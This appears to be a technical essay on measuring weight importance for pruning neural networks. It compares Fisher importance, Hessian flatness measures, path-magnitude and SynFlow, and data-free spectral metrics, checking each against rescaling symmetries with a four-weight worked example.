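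g(Dθ) = D^{-1} g(θ).

A weight that becomes ten times larger gets a gradient ten times smaller. The Fisher matrix averages g g^T over inputs from q(x) and outputs from the model. Both networks receive the same inputs and have the same output distribution for each, so D^{-1} factors out of the average on both sides:

F(Dθ) = D^{-1} F(θ) D^{-1}.

Rescaling divides F_ii by the square of the i-th entry of D and multiplies w_i^2 by the same number, so their product, the Fisher importance, does not change.

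In the four-weight network, with independent standard normal inputs and output noise of variance 1, rescaling the second neuron by 10 has these effects:

| Weight | Value before | F_ii before | Value after | F_ii after | Fisher importance, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| v1 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 18 |
| u2 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.08 | 8 |
| v2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50 | 8 |

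Deleting either weight of the first neuron causes an average KL divergence of 9, and deleting either weight of the second causes one of 4. Each divergence is exactly half the deleted weight's importance.

The diagonal entry F_ii alone is not invariant under rescaling. In the table, u2 has the largest entry before the rescaling and the smallest after it. A score that uses F_ii without the squared weight is therefore as arbitrary as magnitude, but it errs in the opposite direction, because scaling a weight up increases its magnitude and decreases its F_ii.

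The proof holds for any change d, including deleting a whole group of weights, because rescaling turns d into Dd and the D's cancel in the Fisher length. For a linear symmetry A that is not diagonal, the same steps give F(Aθ) = A^{-T} F(θ) A^{-1}, so the change d at θ has the same length as Ad at Aθ. But if A mixes weights, as a change of basis in an attention head does, the Fisher importance of a single entry depends on the basis. Deleting the entire value matrix still has an invariant Fisher length, because a change of basis leaves a zero matrix at zero.

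### Flat minima and earlier uses of the same product

The same algebra poses a problem for a popular explanation of why neural networks perform well on new data, which is that training finds flat minima, settings surrounded by a wide region of low loss. Researchers often measured flatness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that rescaling a ReLU network turns the Hessian H into D^{-1} H D^{-1}. Rescaling can therefore turn any minimum with a nonzero Hessian into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large.

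In the four-weight network, if the data come from f with noise of variance 1 and the loss is half the average squared error, the Hessian equals F. Its block for the second neuron has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which is 8.5 at (1, 4) and 50.08 at (10, 0.4). By this measure, the minimum is almost six times sharper at (10, 0.4), although the function is the same.

Dinh and colleagues also considered the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a given tolerance. They proved that, for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is entirely zero, because the region extends without limit along the rescalings. The volume therefore cannot be used to distinguish between these minima.

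Later work corrected the Hessian measures by multiplying curvature by squared weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the squared length of a layer's weight vector, which makes the measure invariant to rescaling whole layers. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) extends the invariance to rescaling individual neurons. Fisher importance also multiplies curvature by squared weights, but does so separately for each weight.

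Pruning researchers had been using nearly the same product since 1990, when LeCun, Denker and Solla published *Optimal Brain Damage*. It scores a weight by ½ w_i^2 H_ii, an estimate of how much the training loss rises when the weight is set to zero. The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum, so the first-order term vanishes, and it ignores interactions between weights. H transforms like F under rescaling, so this score is also invariant. The two matrices agree when the model's output distributions match those of the data, but F_ii, unlike H_ii, can never be negative.

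Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the diagonal of F to keep a network from forgetting an old task while it learns a new one. It adds a penalty proportional to F_ii (w_i − w_i*)^2, where w_i* is the weight's value after training on the old task. If a weight moves to zero, the penalty is proportional to F_ii (w_i*)^2, which is the weight's Fisher importance for the old task.

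### Directions of zero length

The step (1, −4) at (u2, v2) = (1, 4) has a Fisher length of zero, and every ReLU neuron has such a direction. For a neuron with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, the identity behind the conservation law for gradient flow holds for log p as well as for the loss:

u · g_u − v g_v = 0,

where g_u and g_v are the parts of the gradient that belong to u and v. The change d = (u, −v) therefore satisfies g^T d = 0 for every input and output. Its Fisher length is the average of (g^T d)^2, which is zero whatever the input distribution.

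The same equation explains why u and v tie within each neuron in the table. Since u · g_u equals v g_v, their average squares are also equal. So the Fisher length of deleting all of a neuron's incoming weights always equals that of deleting its outgoing weight. One would want a measure of importance to rate the two deletions equally, because either one silences the neuron, but the stored magnitudes of the incoming and outgoing weights need not be equal.

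F is not a proper metric on the weights because some directions have zero length, as Dinh and colleagues also point out. Dong and Cheng avoid this problem in shallow networks by merging all equivalent weight settings into a single point. They call a setting regular if the rescalings account for every direction that leaves the function unchanged to first order. Dead neurons and neurons that duplicate each other's features typically violate this condition. At a regular setting, every remaining direction in the merged space changes the function, so F is a proper metric there as long as the inputs are varied enough to reveal the change. Fisher importance doesn't require this merging, since it never uses the inverse of F.

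### Chentsov's theorem

The uniqueness claim goes back to a theorem by Nikolai Chentsov, which concerns changes to probability distributions rather than to networks. If the outcomes have probabilities p_i and a small change adds u_i to each p_i, the squared length of the change under the Fisher metric is the sum of u_i^2 / p_i.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and, after each tails, rolls a die and records whether it shows 1 or 2, or a higher number. The record has three possible outcomes, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The number rolled adds no information about the coin, so the difference between a fair coin and a slightly biased one should be the same with or without the die. Raising the probability of heads by 0.1 has a squared Fisher length of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 for the coin alone. With the die, it is 0.02 + 0.0067 + 0.0133, also 0.04. The squared Euclidean length, however, falls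 from 0.02 to about 0.0156.

Chentsov proved that only the Fisher metric, up to a constant factor, keeps lengths the same when outcomes are split in fixed proportions. *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) gives the exact statement: if there is one metric for distributions over two outcomes, another for three, and so on, and no such split ever changes a length, then every one of these metrics is the Fisher metric multiplied by the same positive constant.

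*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) outlines the proof. When all outcomes are equally likely, relabelling them cannot change the metric, so it must be the sum of the u_i^2, up to a constant. Splitting the second outcome of (1/4, 3/4) into three equal parts gives a uniform distribution, so the metric at (1/4, 3/4) follows from the uniform case. The same method works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the result to irrational ones.

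The theorem assumes that squared length is a positive quadratic function of the change and varies smoothly with the distribution. It also requires a finite set of outcomes, as when a language model chooses from a fixed vocabulary. Versions for continuous outcomes require stronger assumptions. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (2017) compares several of these versions, including one that requires invariance under every smooth, invertible relabelling of the outcomes. It argues that such requirements are too strong for exponential families, a class that includes the normal distributions. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) shows that the Fisher metric also follows, up to a constant, from the condition that random processing of an outcome never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.

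None of these conditions involves weights, but Sun gives a formula that relates the Fisher metric to the weights of a classifier. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits, the scores that the network turns into probabilities, with respect to the weights. For each input, the Fisher matrix of the weights is J^T I J, where I is the Fisher matrix of the logits.

The invariance under rescaling comes entirely from J, which becomes J D^{-1}. Replacing I with any other matrix that depends only on the outputs would keep the squared weight times the diagonal entry invariant. The identity matrix, for example, would measure importance by the squared change in the logits.

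Chentsov's theorem is a reason to prefer the Fisher information matrix I to these alternatives. The choice matters in practice. For a yes-or-no output with probability p, a small logit shift of s has squared length p(1 − p)s^2 under the Fisher metric. That is 0.25 s^2 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 s^2 at p = 0.99, because the same shift hardly changes a confident prediction. With the identity matrix, the squared length would be s^2 in both cases.

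### Distributions that depend on an input

A language model has a separate output distribution for each input, so a measure of importance has to combine many Fisher lengths into one. *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* (Lebanon, 2012) extends Chentsov's approach to this case. Lebanon's transformations split outputs in proportions that may depend on the input, and also split inputs. Requiring invariance under all these transformations leads, up to a constant, to a sum of the Fisher lengths at each input, with every input counted equally.

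Montúfar and colleagues found an error in this argument. When one of Lebanon's transformations splits an input, it also divides the input's output probabilities among the parts, so the probabilities for each part no longer add up to 1. This is correct for joint probabilities of inputs and outputs, but not for probabilities of outputs given an input. Montúfar and colleagues instead copied the input's whole output distribution to each part. If every input splits into the same number of copies, equal weighting is again the only possibility. They proved that no metric is invariant if the number of copies can differ between inputs.

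The average Fisher length of a change to the weights depends on how the inputs are counted. Suppose a change has a Fisher length of 1 at input A and 4 at input B, for an average of 2.5. If A is counted as two inputs, such as the same prompt with and without a trailing space, and the model treats them identically, the average drops to (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2, even though the model and the change are the same.

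Giving the inputs probabilities solves the problem. If A and B each have probability ½, the two versions of A can share A's half, and the weighted average stays at 2.5. Montúfar and colleagues proved that if a metric may depend on an input distribution, and versions of an input split its probability, the only continuous choice, up to a constant, is the weighted average of Fisher lengths, d^T F d.

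A uniqueness theorem for networks gives one metric for each input distribution but does not specify which distribution to use. When the problem supplies a natural distribution, Montúfar and colleagues recommend weighting the inputs by it. When the inputs are interchangeable, they recommend equal weights.

### The objection that every metric is invariant

Kristiadi and colleagues argue that invariance should not decide the choice of metric, because every metric is invariant if one converts it correctly. In one experiment, they trained two image classifiers, one with stochastic gradient descent and one with Adam, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which was about 1,532 for the first and 1,930 for the second. When they recorded the first network's weights at half their values without converting the metric, its trace rose to 6,144. At double their values, it fell to 384, so either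 network could come out sharper depending on the units.

They accept that the Fisher matrix is convenient because standard software for computing derivatives converts it automatically when a network is reparameterized. But the same is true of a large family of matrices of the form J^T A J, averaged over data. They recommend judging the Fisher metric by its more distinctive properties, such as its statistical efficiency.

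This objection is correct for changes of coordinates but not for symmetries, which move the network to a setting where the metric already has a value. By the proof above, the Fisher metric's value at a rescaled setting always equals the value converted from the original setting. The Euclidean metric is the identity at both (1, 4) and (10, 0.4), but converting it from the first setting to the second would give diagonal entries of 0.01 and 100. Its actual and converted values agree only for symmetries that preserve ordinary distance, such as permutations, sign flips and rotations. Someone who downloads a rescaled model also has no record of D, so they could not do the conversion.

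A weaker form of the objection survives. Although a lack of invariance under rescaling can rule out a measure, invariance is not enough to show that a measure is good, and the Fisher metric is not the only metric that rescaling preserves. Another comes from using Euclidean length in the balanced network and carrying it over to every rescaled version, which gives balanced magnitude. The path-magnitude of Gonon and colleagues is also invariant, though it is not a metric. Even a useless metric can qualify. A diagonal metric with entries 1/w_i^2 obeys the same rule as F under rescaling, but it gives every nonzero weight an importance of w_i^2 / w_i^2 = 1.

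Recent research on sharpness supports this. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well pairs of measures explain the gap between training and test loss across many networks. They treat scale invariance as desirable but not required, and point out that it does not make a measure well posed. The length of the weight vector changes under rescaling but still worked well in some settings, such as stochastic gradient descent with weight decay.

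Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, obtain invariance in another way, by dividing each eigenvalue of a layer's Hessian by their sum and measuring how uneven the resulting shares are. Rescaling the whole layer multiplies every eigenvalue by the same factor, so the shares stay the same, but rescaling a single neuron would change them. Their measure discards the overall amount of curvature, which Fisher importance depends on. Both studies concern how well whole networks perform on new data, so they do not settle which weights to prune.

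### Deleting a weight is a large change

The Fisher length is reliable only for small changes, and a deletion can be a large one. In the four-weight network, it is exact for deleting single weights but wrong for deleting u2 and v2 together. That deletion is a change of (−1, −4), with a Fisher length of 8 + 16 + 8 = 32. The correct figure is 8, because deleting both weights has the same effect as deleting one. The linear approximation counts the loss of the neuron's contribution twice, once for each weight, so the squared result is four times too large. The Fisher length is also 32 when the weights are rescaled to (10, 0.4), so rescaling does not change the error.

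Normalization produces the opposite error. Take a neuron with two independent standard normal inputs, followed by batch normalization that recomputes its statistics from the data. With a large batch, its output is (w1 x1 + w2 x2) / √(w1² + w2²). Multiplying both weights by a positive number doesn't change this output, so the direction (w1, w2) has a Fisher length of zero. Deleting both weights changes them by (−w1, −w2), which also has a Fisher length of zero, even though the deletion eliminates the neuron's output. The same holds for a whole weight matrix followed directly by layer normalization or RMSNorm.

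Fisher importance can also badly misestimate the effect of deleting a single weight. Let w1 = 1 and w2 = 10, and treat the neuron's output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The Fisher importance of both weights is about 0.0098. Twice the actual KL divergence is about 0.0099 for deleting w1, close to the estimate, but about 1.80 for deleting w2. Weight magnitude therefore ranks the two weights correctly in this example, while Fisher importance does not distinguish them. Shrinking w2 slightly has little effect because the normalization compensates, but removing it leaves an output that depends only on x1.

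Cheng and colleagues found signs of the same problem in trained networks. They multiplied the Hessian by the weights' absolute values on both sides, which makes its diagonal entries w_i^2 H_ii, twice the *Optimal Brain Damage* scores. They compared this local measure with the actual rise in the loss after substantial random changes to the weights, scaled in proportion to each weight. The measured rise often accounted much better for differences in generalization, and the local measure could fail. The size of the changes usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue.

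Curved coordinates cause a further difficulty. The conversion rule for metrics applies to small changes, and a change all the way to zero corresponds to different vectors in different coordinates. Suppose someone records a positive weight w as c = w³. Setting it to zero then changes c by −w³. The diagonal entry for c is F_ii divided by the square of dc/dw = 3w², so the Fisher length comes to

w⁶ F_ii / (9w⁴) = w² F_ii / 9.

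For u2 this gives 8/9 instead of 8, for the same deletion in the same network. Recording some weights directly and others as cubes could therefore change their ranking. With c = log w, a weight of zero lies infinitely far away. Kristiadi and colleagues mention a practical example, weight normalization, which stores a weight vector as a length and a direction and so has to exclude the zero vector, which has no direction. Rescaling avoids these problems because it is linear. One can also reply that the ordinary weights are the natural coordinates because pruning sets those numbers to zero.

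One can avoid both difficulties by deleting the weight, running the network on sample inputs and measuring the KL divergence directly. The result is invariant under rescaling, because deleting the same weight from two rescaled versions of a network leaves two networks that compute the same function as each other. It also doesn't depend on how the weights are recorded. But this method takes a separate run for every weight, which is infeasible for a model with billions of them, whereas gradients give estimates of all the F_ii together.

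Even the direct measurement requires choosing a divergence, and Chentsov's theorem does not determine which one to use. Sun notes that the Fisher matrix describes the local behaviour of every f-divergence, a family that includes the KL divergence in both directions. For large changes, these divergences disagree. If deleting a weight moves the probability of an answer from 0.5 to 0.51, the KL divergence is about 0.0002 in either direction. If it moves the probability from 0.5 to 0.99, the KL divergence is 1.61 in one direction and 0.64 in the other.

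## The view that invariance can be had without data

Measuring how a deletion changes the output requires a set of inputs, whether one uses the Fisher matrix or runs the pruned network. Someone who downloads a model may not have its training data or know which inputs it will receive in use. A third group of researchers therefore looks for quantities that depend only on the weights and do not change under rescaling.

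### Path products

Gonon and colleagues start from the vector of path products that PathCond also uses, which they call the path-lifting. It has one entry for each path from an input to an output. The four-weight network has two paths, with products u1 v1 = 6 and u2 v2 = 4, so its path-lifting is (6, 4).

Rescaling a hidden neuron cannot change this vector. Rescaling multiplies the neuron's incoming weights by λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ. A path through the neuron uses exactly one of each, so λ cancels. If the neuron has a bias, some paths start at the neuron and have the bias as their first factor. Rescaling multiplies the bias by λ too, so λ also cancels in these paths.

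The network's output is a sum over paths. If every neuron on a path is active, the path contributes the product of its weights times the input it starts from. Otherwise it contributes nothing. In the four-weight network, the output is 6 x1 + 4 x2 when both inputs are positive, and the second term disappears when x2 is negative. The inputs therefore determine which paths are active, and the path products determine how strongly those paths transmit them.

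### A bound that holds for every input

Gonon and colleagues use path products to limit how far the output can move when the weights change from θ to θ'. If no weight changes sign, then for every input x

change in output ≤ max(1, largest |x_k|) × the sum over paths of |Φ_p(θ) − Φ_p(θ')|,

where Φ_p is the product along path p. With several outputs, the left side adds up their absolute changes.

The proof moves the weights from θ to θ' along a curve on which every weight keeps its sign and its absolute value changes by a constant ratio. Neurons switch on or off only finitely many times along the curve. Between two switches the set of active paths is fixed, so the output changes by at most the change in the path products times the largest input. Each path product either only rises or only falls along the curve, so its changes between switches add up to exactly the difference between its values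 at θ and θ'.

The bound can fail without the condition on signs. A neuron with u = v = 1 computes max(0, x), and one with u = v = −1 computes −max(0, −x). Both have a path product of 1, so the right side of the bound would be zero and the outputs would have to be equal, but at x = 1 they are 1 and 0. Deleting a weight never flips a sign, so the bound always applies to pruning.

Deleting one weight sets the product of every path through it to zero and leaves the other paths unchanged. The sum on the right is then the weight's path-magnitude, which is the sum of the absolute products of the paths through it. In the four-weight network, u1 and v1 have a path-magnitude of 6, and u2 and v2 have a path-magnitude of 4, before and after any rescaling. If the inputs stay between −1 and 1, deleting u2 changes the output by at most 4, and by exactly 4 when x2 = 1.

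For several deletions, adding the path-magnitudes gives a bound on the change in output. Deleting both u2 and v2 gives a bound of 8, although the output still changes by at most 4. The Fisher length also counts this loss twice, which makes its estimate wrong, while the path-magnitude sum remains a valid bound but is looser than necessary.

Path-magnitude can be computed without listing the paths. In a plain network without biases, replacing every weight with its absolute value and feeding in an input of all ones makes every neuron active. The outputs then add up to the sum of all absolute path products, which Gonon and colleagues call the path-norm. Automatic differentiation gives the derivative of this sum with respect to every weight, and multiplying each derivative by its weight gives the path-magnitudes. In the four-weight network, the path-norm is 10. Its derivative with respect to u2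 is 4, so the path-magnitude of u2 is 4 × 1 = 4. After the rescaling to (10, 0.4), the derivative is 0.4 and the path-magnitude is still 0.4 × 10 = 4.

In Gonon and colleagues' tests, scoring all 12 million weights of a ResNet-18 this way took 32 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for magnitude and 155 for an estimate of the *Optimal Brain Damage* score from a batch of 128 images. In their pruning experiment, path-magnitude withstood random rescaling but did slightly worse than magnitude on the weights as trained.

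### SynFlow, an earlier version of the same score

Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues had already used this computation in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020). Their method, SynFlow, prunes a network before training. It takes the absolute weights, feeds in all ones, and scores each weight by its value times the derivative of the summed output. They also note that the summed output is the path-norm and that a weight's score is the part of the norm contributed by paths through that weight. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020) derives the equality for layered networks without biases. It presents the score as a first-order approximation to the drop in the path-norm when a weight is deleted. The approximation is in fact exact, because no path uses the same weight twice, so the norm is linear in each absolute weight.

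So the two scores are equal for plain networks without biases, but they can differ when biases are present, because SynFlow's formula contains only the weight matrices. If the second neuron has a bias of 3, the path that starts at the bias adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the path-magnitude of v2, raising it to 16, while the SynFlow score stays at 4.

The methods also differ in how often they score the network. Gonon and colleagues score a trained network once, while Tanaka and colleagues recompute the scores over 100 rounds of deletion. They recompute because the scores in each layer of a plain network add up to the same total, the path-norm. If that total is 10, a layer with 100 weights has an average score of 0.1 and a layer with 10,000 weights has an average of 0.001. Deleting the lowest scores all at once can therefore remove every weight in the largest layer and disconnect the network's input from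 its output. Recomputing prevents this because the scores of a layer's remaining weights rise as the layer shrinks.

Across 12 combinations of architecture and image dataset, SynFlow gave the best accuracy once fewer than about one weight in 30 remained. It chooses which weights to prune without any data, while two of its competitors, SNIP and GraSP, use gradients on training examples. Tanaka and colleagues conclude that pruning before training does not require data.

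This result is weak evidence about which weights matter in a trained network. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* tested SynFlow before training by keeping the number of weights it deleted from each layer but choosing those weights at random. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, so SynFlow's success there came from how many weights it removed from each layer, not from how it ranked weights within a layer. When SynFlow pruned networks after training, shuffling its choices reduced accuracy on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 at high levels of pruning but raised it on ResNet-20.

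Before training, real data may help little in choosing which weights to delete. Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Pruning at Initialization*, replaced the images that pruning methods use with random noise, then trained the pruned networks on real images. With 90 percent of a ResNet-20 deleted, using noise lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 87.3 to 86.3 percent for GraSP, which scores untrained weights, but from 89.6 to 85.5 percent for iterative magnitude pruning, which trains the network before choosing what to delete. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone, so its larger drop suggests that the weights had absorbed information about the images during training.

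### Invariant products in attention

Gonon and colleagues' framework covers convolutions, pooling, skip connections and batch normalization, but not attention. For an attention head, the natural counterparts of path products are W_V W_O and W_Q W_Kᵀ, which stay the same under a change of basis inside the head. Rotary position encoding inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between two positions, so there is a separate query-key product for each distance. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) points out that neither residual connections nor normalization removes the freedom to change basis. Zhao and colleagues add that the heads in a layer can be reordered, so a head's number is also arbitrary.

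*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) extends the query-key symmetry to heads with biases and describes a further freedom in the key bias. Attention uses the softmax function to turn a position's scores into weights, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged. A key bias adds the same amount to every score that a given query produces, so in a head without rotary encoding it can have any magnitude without affecting the network's predictions.

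Working with products leaves fewer things to score. The size of W_V W_O, measured for example by its Frobenius norm, gives a score for a whole head but not for individual entries of W_V. The product also changes when scale moves between the normalization gains and the matrices that follow them, so one has to multiply the gains into those matrices first, as *LIRQuant* does.

### A test of scores based on singular values

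A popular family of data-free metrics measures each weight matrix W by the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. Researchers have used these metrics to decide how heavily to prune each layer of a language model and to set layers' learning rates. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tested whether these metrics reflect how well a layer works.

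Rescaling alone is enough to rule out most of the metrics. Rescaling a layer's matrix by b multiplies its eigenvalues by b², so the largest eigenvalue, the sum of the eigenvalues and other metrics that depend on their size can become arbitrarily large or small.

Only one of these metrics, alpha, stays the same when all the eigenvalues are multiplied by a common factor. Alpha is the exponent of the power law that best fits the distribution of the eigenvalues, and the usual estimate uses only the ratio of each eigenvalue to the smallest one in the fit, so the factor cancels. Alpha's advocates regard values between 2 and 6 as the sign of a well-trained layer.

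To test alpha, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 ReLU neurons to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They then altered one layer at a time, either resetting it to its values before training or drawing new random values from the same distribution. Resetting the first layer reduced accuracy by 40 percentage points, but resetting the third, fourth or fifth reduced it by less than 2. Drawing new values for any layer reduced accuracy to about chance. Alpha took much the same range of values in all these cases, although a useful metric should distinguish them.

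The researchers also randomized layers, ten times each, in two public image classifiers (ResNet34 and a vision transformer, ViT) and two public language models (GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large). The table gives the rank correlations between alpha and performance, where 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MNIST networks | −0.053 | −0.035 |
| ResNet34 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
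| ViT | −0.036 | −0.022 |
| GPT-2 | −0.038 | −0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.134 | −0.089 |

In ResNet34, many randomized layers had an alpha in the recommended range even though the model's accuracy was close to chance. In the vision transformer, many randomized layers had an alpha far outside that range, but accuracy barely changed. Small networks reached about the same accuracy whether alpha was kept within 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 during training.

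Mason-Williams and colleagues call their interventions functionally preserving reparametrisations, but these are not exact symmetries. Resetting the fourth layer of an MNIST network left the predicted digit unchanged for about 97 percent of test images, yet the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs was 0.31, a considerable change in the probabilities. The agreement also holds only on test images, so such a reset is at best an approximate data-dependent symmetry, one that preserves the outputs on a given set of inputs but not on all inputs. A metric could therefore change under these resets and still measure the whole function faithfully.

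The lack of correlation with performance does not depend on how exact the resets are. It shows that a weight-only score can be invariant under rescaling and still carry almost no information about whether a layer works. It does not discredit path-magnitude, which the researchers did not test and which has a different purpose. Neither path-magnitude nor Fisher importance measures how good a network is. Changing v2 from 4 to −4 would ruin the four-weight network but leave every path-magnitude unchanged and, for independent standard normal inputs, every Fisher importance as well.

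### The scale of the inputs

Computing path-magnitude involves feeding in ones, and this choice is an assumption about the data. Suppose x2 is a length in centimetres. If someone starts recording it in units of two centimetres, every value halves. For the network to give the same outputs, u2 must change from 1 to 2, while v2 stays at 4.

| | Path-magnitude, neuron 1 | Path-magnitude, neuron 2 | Fisher importance, neuron 1 | Fisher importance, neuron 2 |
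|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 6 | 4 | 18 | 8 |
| x2 in doubled units | 6 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

The second neuron now has a larger path-magnitude than the first, although the network's output for every physical situation is unchanged. The second neuron's Fisher importance stays at 8 because halving the standard deviation of x2 divides the diagonal entry for u2 by 4, from 8 to 2, while the square of u2 rises from 1 to 4. Balanced magnitude fails in the same way, since √|uv| for the second neuron rises from 2 to about 2.83, above the first neuron's 2.45.

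A defender can correctly reply that the change of units is not a symmetry of the network. It changes the function of the recorded numbers from 6 x1 + 4 x2 to 6 x1 + 8 x2, and a measure may treat different functions differently. But the score then describes the network together with a convention for recording inputs. Rescaling a hidden neuron doesn't change the function, because the next layer compensates for it. No layer comes before the inputs, so their scale has to come from outside the network.

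Bar and Giryes study a linear model, whose output is the sum of w_i x_i, when only a random selection of the weights is kept. They show that the expected error is smallest when the probability of keeping w_i is proportional to |w_i| times the norm of input i over the data. SynFlow gives this product if its input is the norms, but its usual input of ones replaces the norms and leaves only |w_i|. If the output has normal noise of variance 1, the Fisher importance of w_i is w_i² times the average of x_i², which is the square of the product of |w_i| and the norm, up to a constant. So in this model the data-free ranking is the Fisher ranking for data in which all inputs have the same norm.

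A similar relation holds in ReLU networks. Gebhart, Saxena and Schrater (2021), in *A Unified Paths Perspective for Pruning at Initialization*, split the gradient of the output into two factors, one that depends on the inputs and one that contains only derivatives of path products. For a single output with noise of variance 1, this gives

F = Jᵀ M J.

Here J holds the derivatives of the path products with respect to the weights. M has one row and one column per path, and each entry averages the product of the two paths' starting inputs over the cases where both are active. In the four-weight network, the diagonal entries of M are ½, so the Fisher importance of u1 is 6² × ½ = 18 and that of u2 is 4² × ½ = 8. If all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and there are no biases, no entry of M exceeds 1 in absolute value, so Fisher importance cannot exceed the square of path-magnitude for any distribution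 of such inputs.

Earlier work treated dependence on data as a matter of degree. *Path-SGD* (2015) trains networks by approximate steepest descent in path products and proves that rescaling does not affect the method. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (2015) places Path-SGD in a family of methods that differ in one matrix. The matrix is diagonal and independent of the data for Path-SGD, and is a covariance matrix computed from the data for batch normalization. Intermediate choices are possible.

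Adding information about the data does not always improve pruning. Gebhart and colleagues replaced SynFlow's ones with the average value of each input. On three image datasets, this version did better than the original when they pruned lightly but generally did worse. But the average is a questionable measure of scale. An input that varies symmetrically around zero has an average of zero however large its values are, so this version would give every weight in the four-weight network a score of zero. Bar and Giryes's analysis calls for the typical size of the input instead, which would be 1.

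Some inputs have a natural scale. Pixel values have a fixed range, and a token is either present in a text or absent. For a language model, the problem would be frequency, because in an input of all ones, a token that appears once in a billion words counts as much as a comma.

### A guarantee without a sample

The bound of Gonon and colleagues requires only a limit on the size of the inputs, not their distribution. If x2 is never positive in the sample used to compute F, the Fisher importance of u2 is 0, even though deleting u2 would change the output by 4 for an input with x2 = 1. The path-magnitude of u2 is 4 regardless of the sample, so it also covers inputs missing from the sample. If each input has its own limit, multiplying every path product by the limit for its starting input also solves the problem of units. In the example with doubled units, the limit on x2 falls from 1 to ½, and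 the result is again 8 × ½ = 4.

However, the bound does not account for cancellation between paths. Suppose a weight of 5 feeds a neuron that passes its output to two identical neurons, each through a weight of 1, and the network then subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The network's output is zero for every input, so deleting the weight of 5 changes nothing and its Fisher importance is zero under every input distribution. Its path-magnitude is still 5 + 5 = 10.

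Positive and negative weights normally offset each other to a large extent in a deep network. In the MNIST networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, a neuron in the middle layers starts with 512 incoming weights whose absolute values add up to about 11. The four middle layers together therefore multiply the sum of absolute path products by about 16,000, while cancellation makes the actual signals shrink. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* reports that on deep residual networks the all-ones computation overflowed single-precision numbers, which can hold values up to about 10³⁸.

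Gonon and colleagues prove that every architecture has a network that attains their bound, but the network in the proof has only one path with nonzero weights, so contributions from different paths cannot cancel. They leave bounds that average over an input distribution to future work. For an ordinary deep network, the bound may be far too loose to show that a weight can be deleted safely, and the case for ranking weights by path-magnitude then depends on how well the pruned networks perform.

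## How much invariance survives in the approximations that are computed

The Fisher matrix has one row and one column per weight, so for a ResNet-18 with 12 million weights it has about 144 trillion entries, which take up about 580 terabytes at four bytes each. Anyone who uses the Fisher metric on a large network therefore computes a smaller approximation. The proof that rescaling leaves Fisher importance unchanged applies to the exact matrix, so invariance has to be checked separately for each approximation.

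Changing the basis between an attention head's value and output matrices is a harder test of invariance than rescaling, because it mixes weights. In the table, the rescaling column is about the importance of a single weight, and the last column is about the estimated length of a given change to the value matrix.

| Quantity | How it differs from the full matrix | Rescaling a neuron | Change of basis in a head |
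|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fisher matrix | Exact | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Diagonal | Only the entries F_ii | Unchanged | Changes |
| Damped diagonal | The same small constant added to every F_ii | Changes | Changes |
| K-FAC, without damping | Two small matrices per layer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Empirical diagonal | Observed labels instead of the model's own outputs | Unchanged | Changes |
| One-probe Hessian diagonal | H_ii estimated from one random vector | Changes | Changes |
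| Recycled Adam accumulator | Squared gradients left over from training | Changes | Changes |
| Weight times input size | Size of the weight's input instead of its gradient | Unchanged only within an output row | Changes |

### The diagonal

The most common approximation keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. Multiplying a weight w_i by λ divides F_ii by λ², so the weight's Fisher importance, which is proportional to w_i²F_ii, stays the same. The exact diagonal loses nothing for deleting single weights, because their importance doesn't depend on the off-diagonal entries.

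The diagonal loses information when several weights change together. Berman and colleagues note that dropping the off-diagonal entries treats the weights as mutually perpendicular directions, which they call "an approximation and not a mild one". In the four-weight network, the direction (1, −4) at (u2, v2) = (1, 4) is that of a very slight rescaling, so its Fisher length is 0, but the diagonal alone gives 8 × 1 + ½ × 16 = 16. At the rescaled setting (10, 0.4), the corresponding direction is (10, −0.4), and the diagonal again gives 0.08 × 100 + 50 × 0.16 = 16, so rescaling doesn't change this large error.

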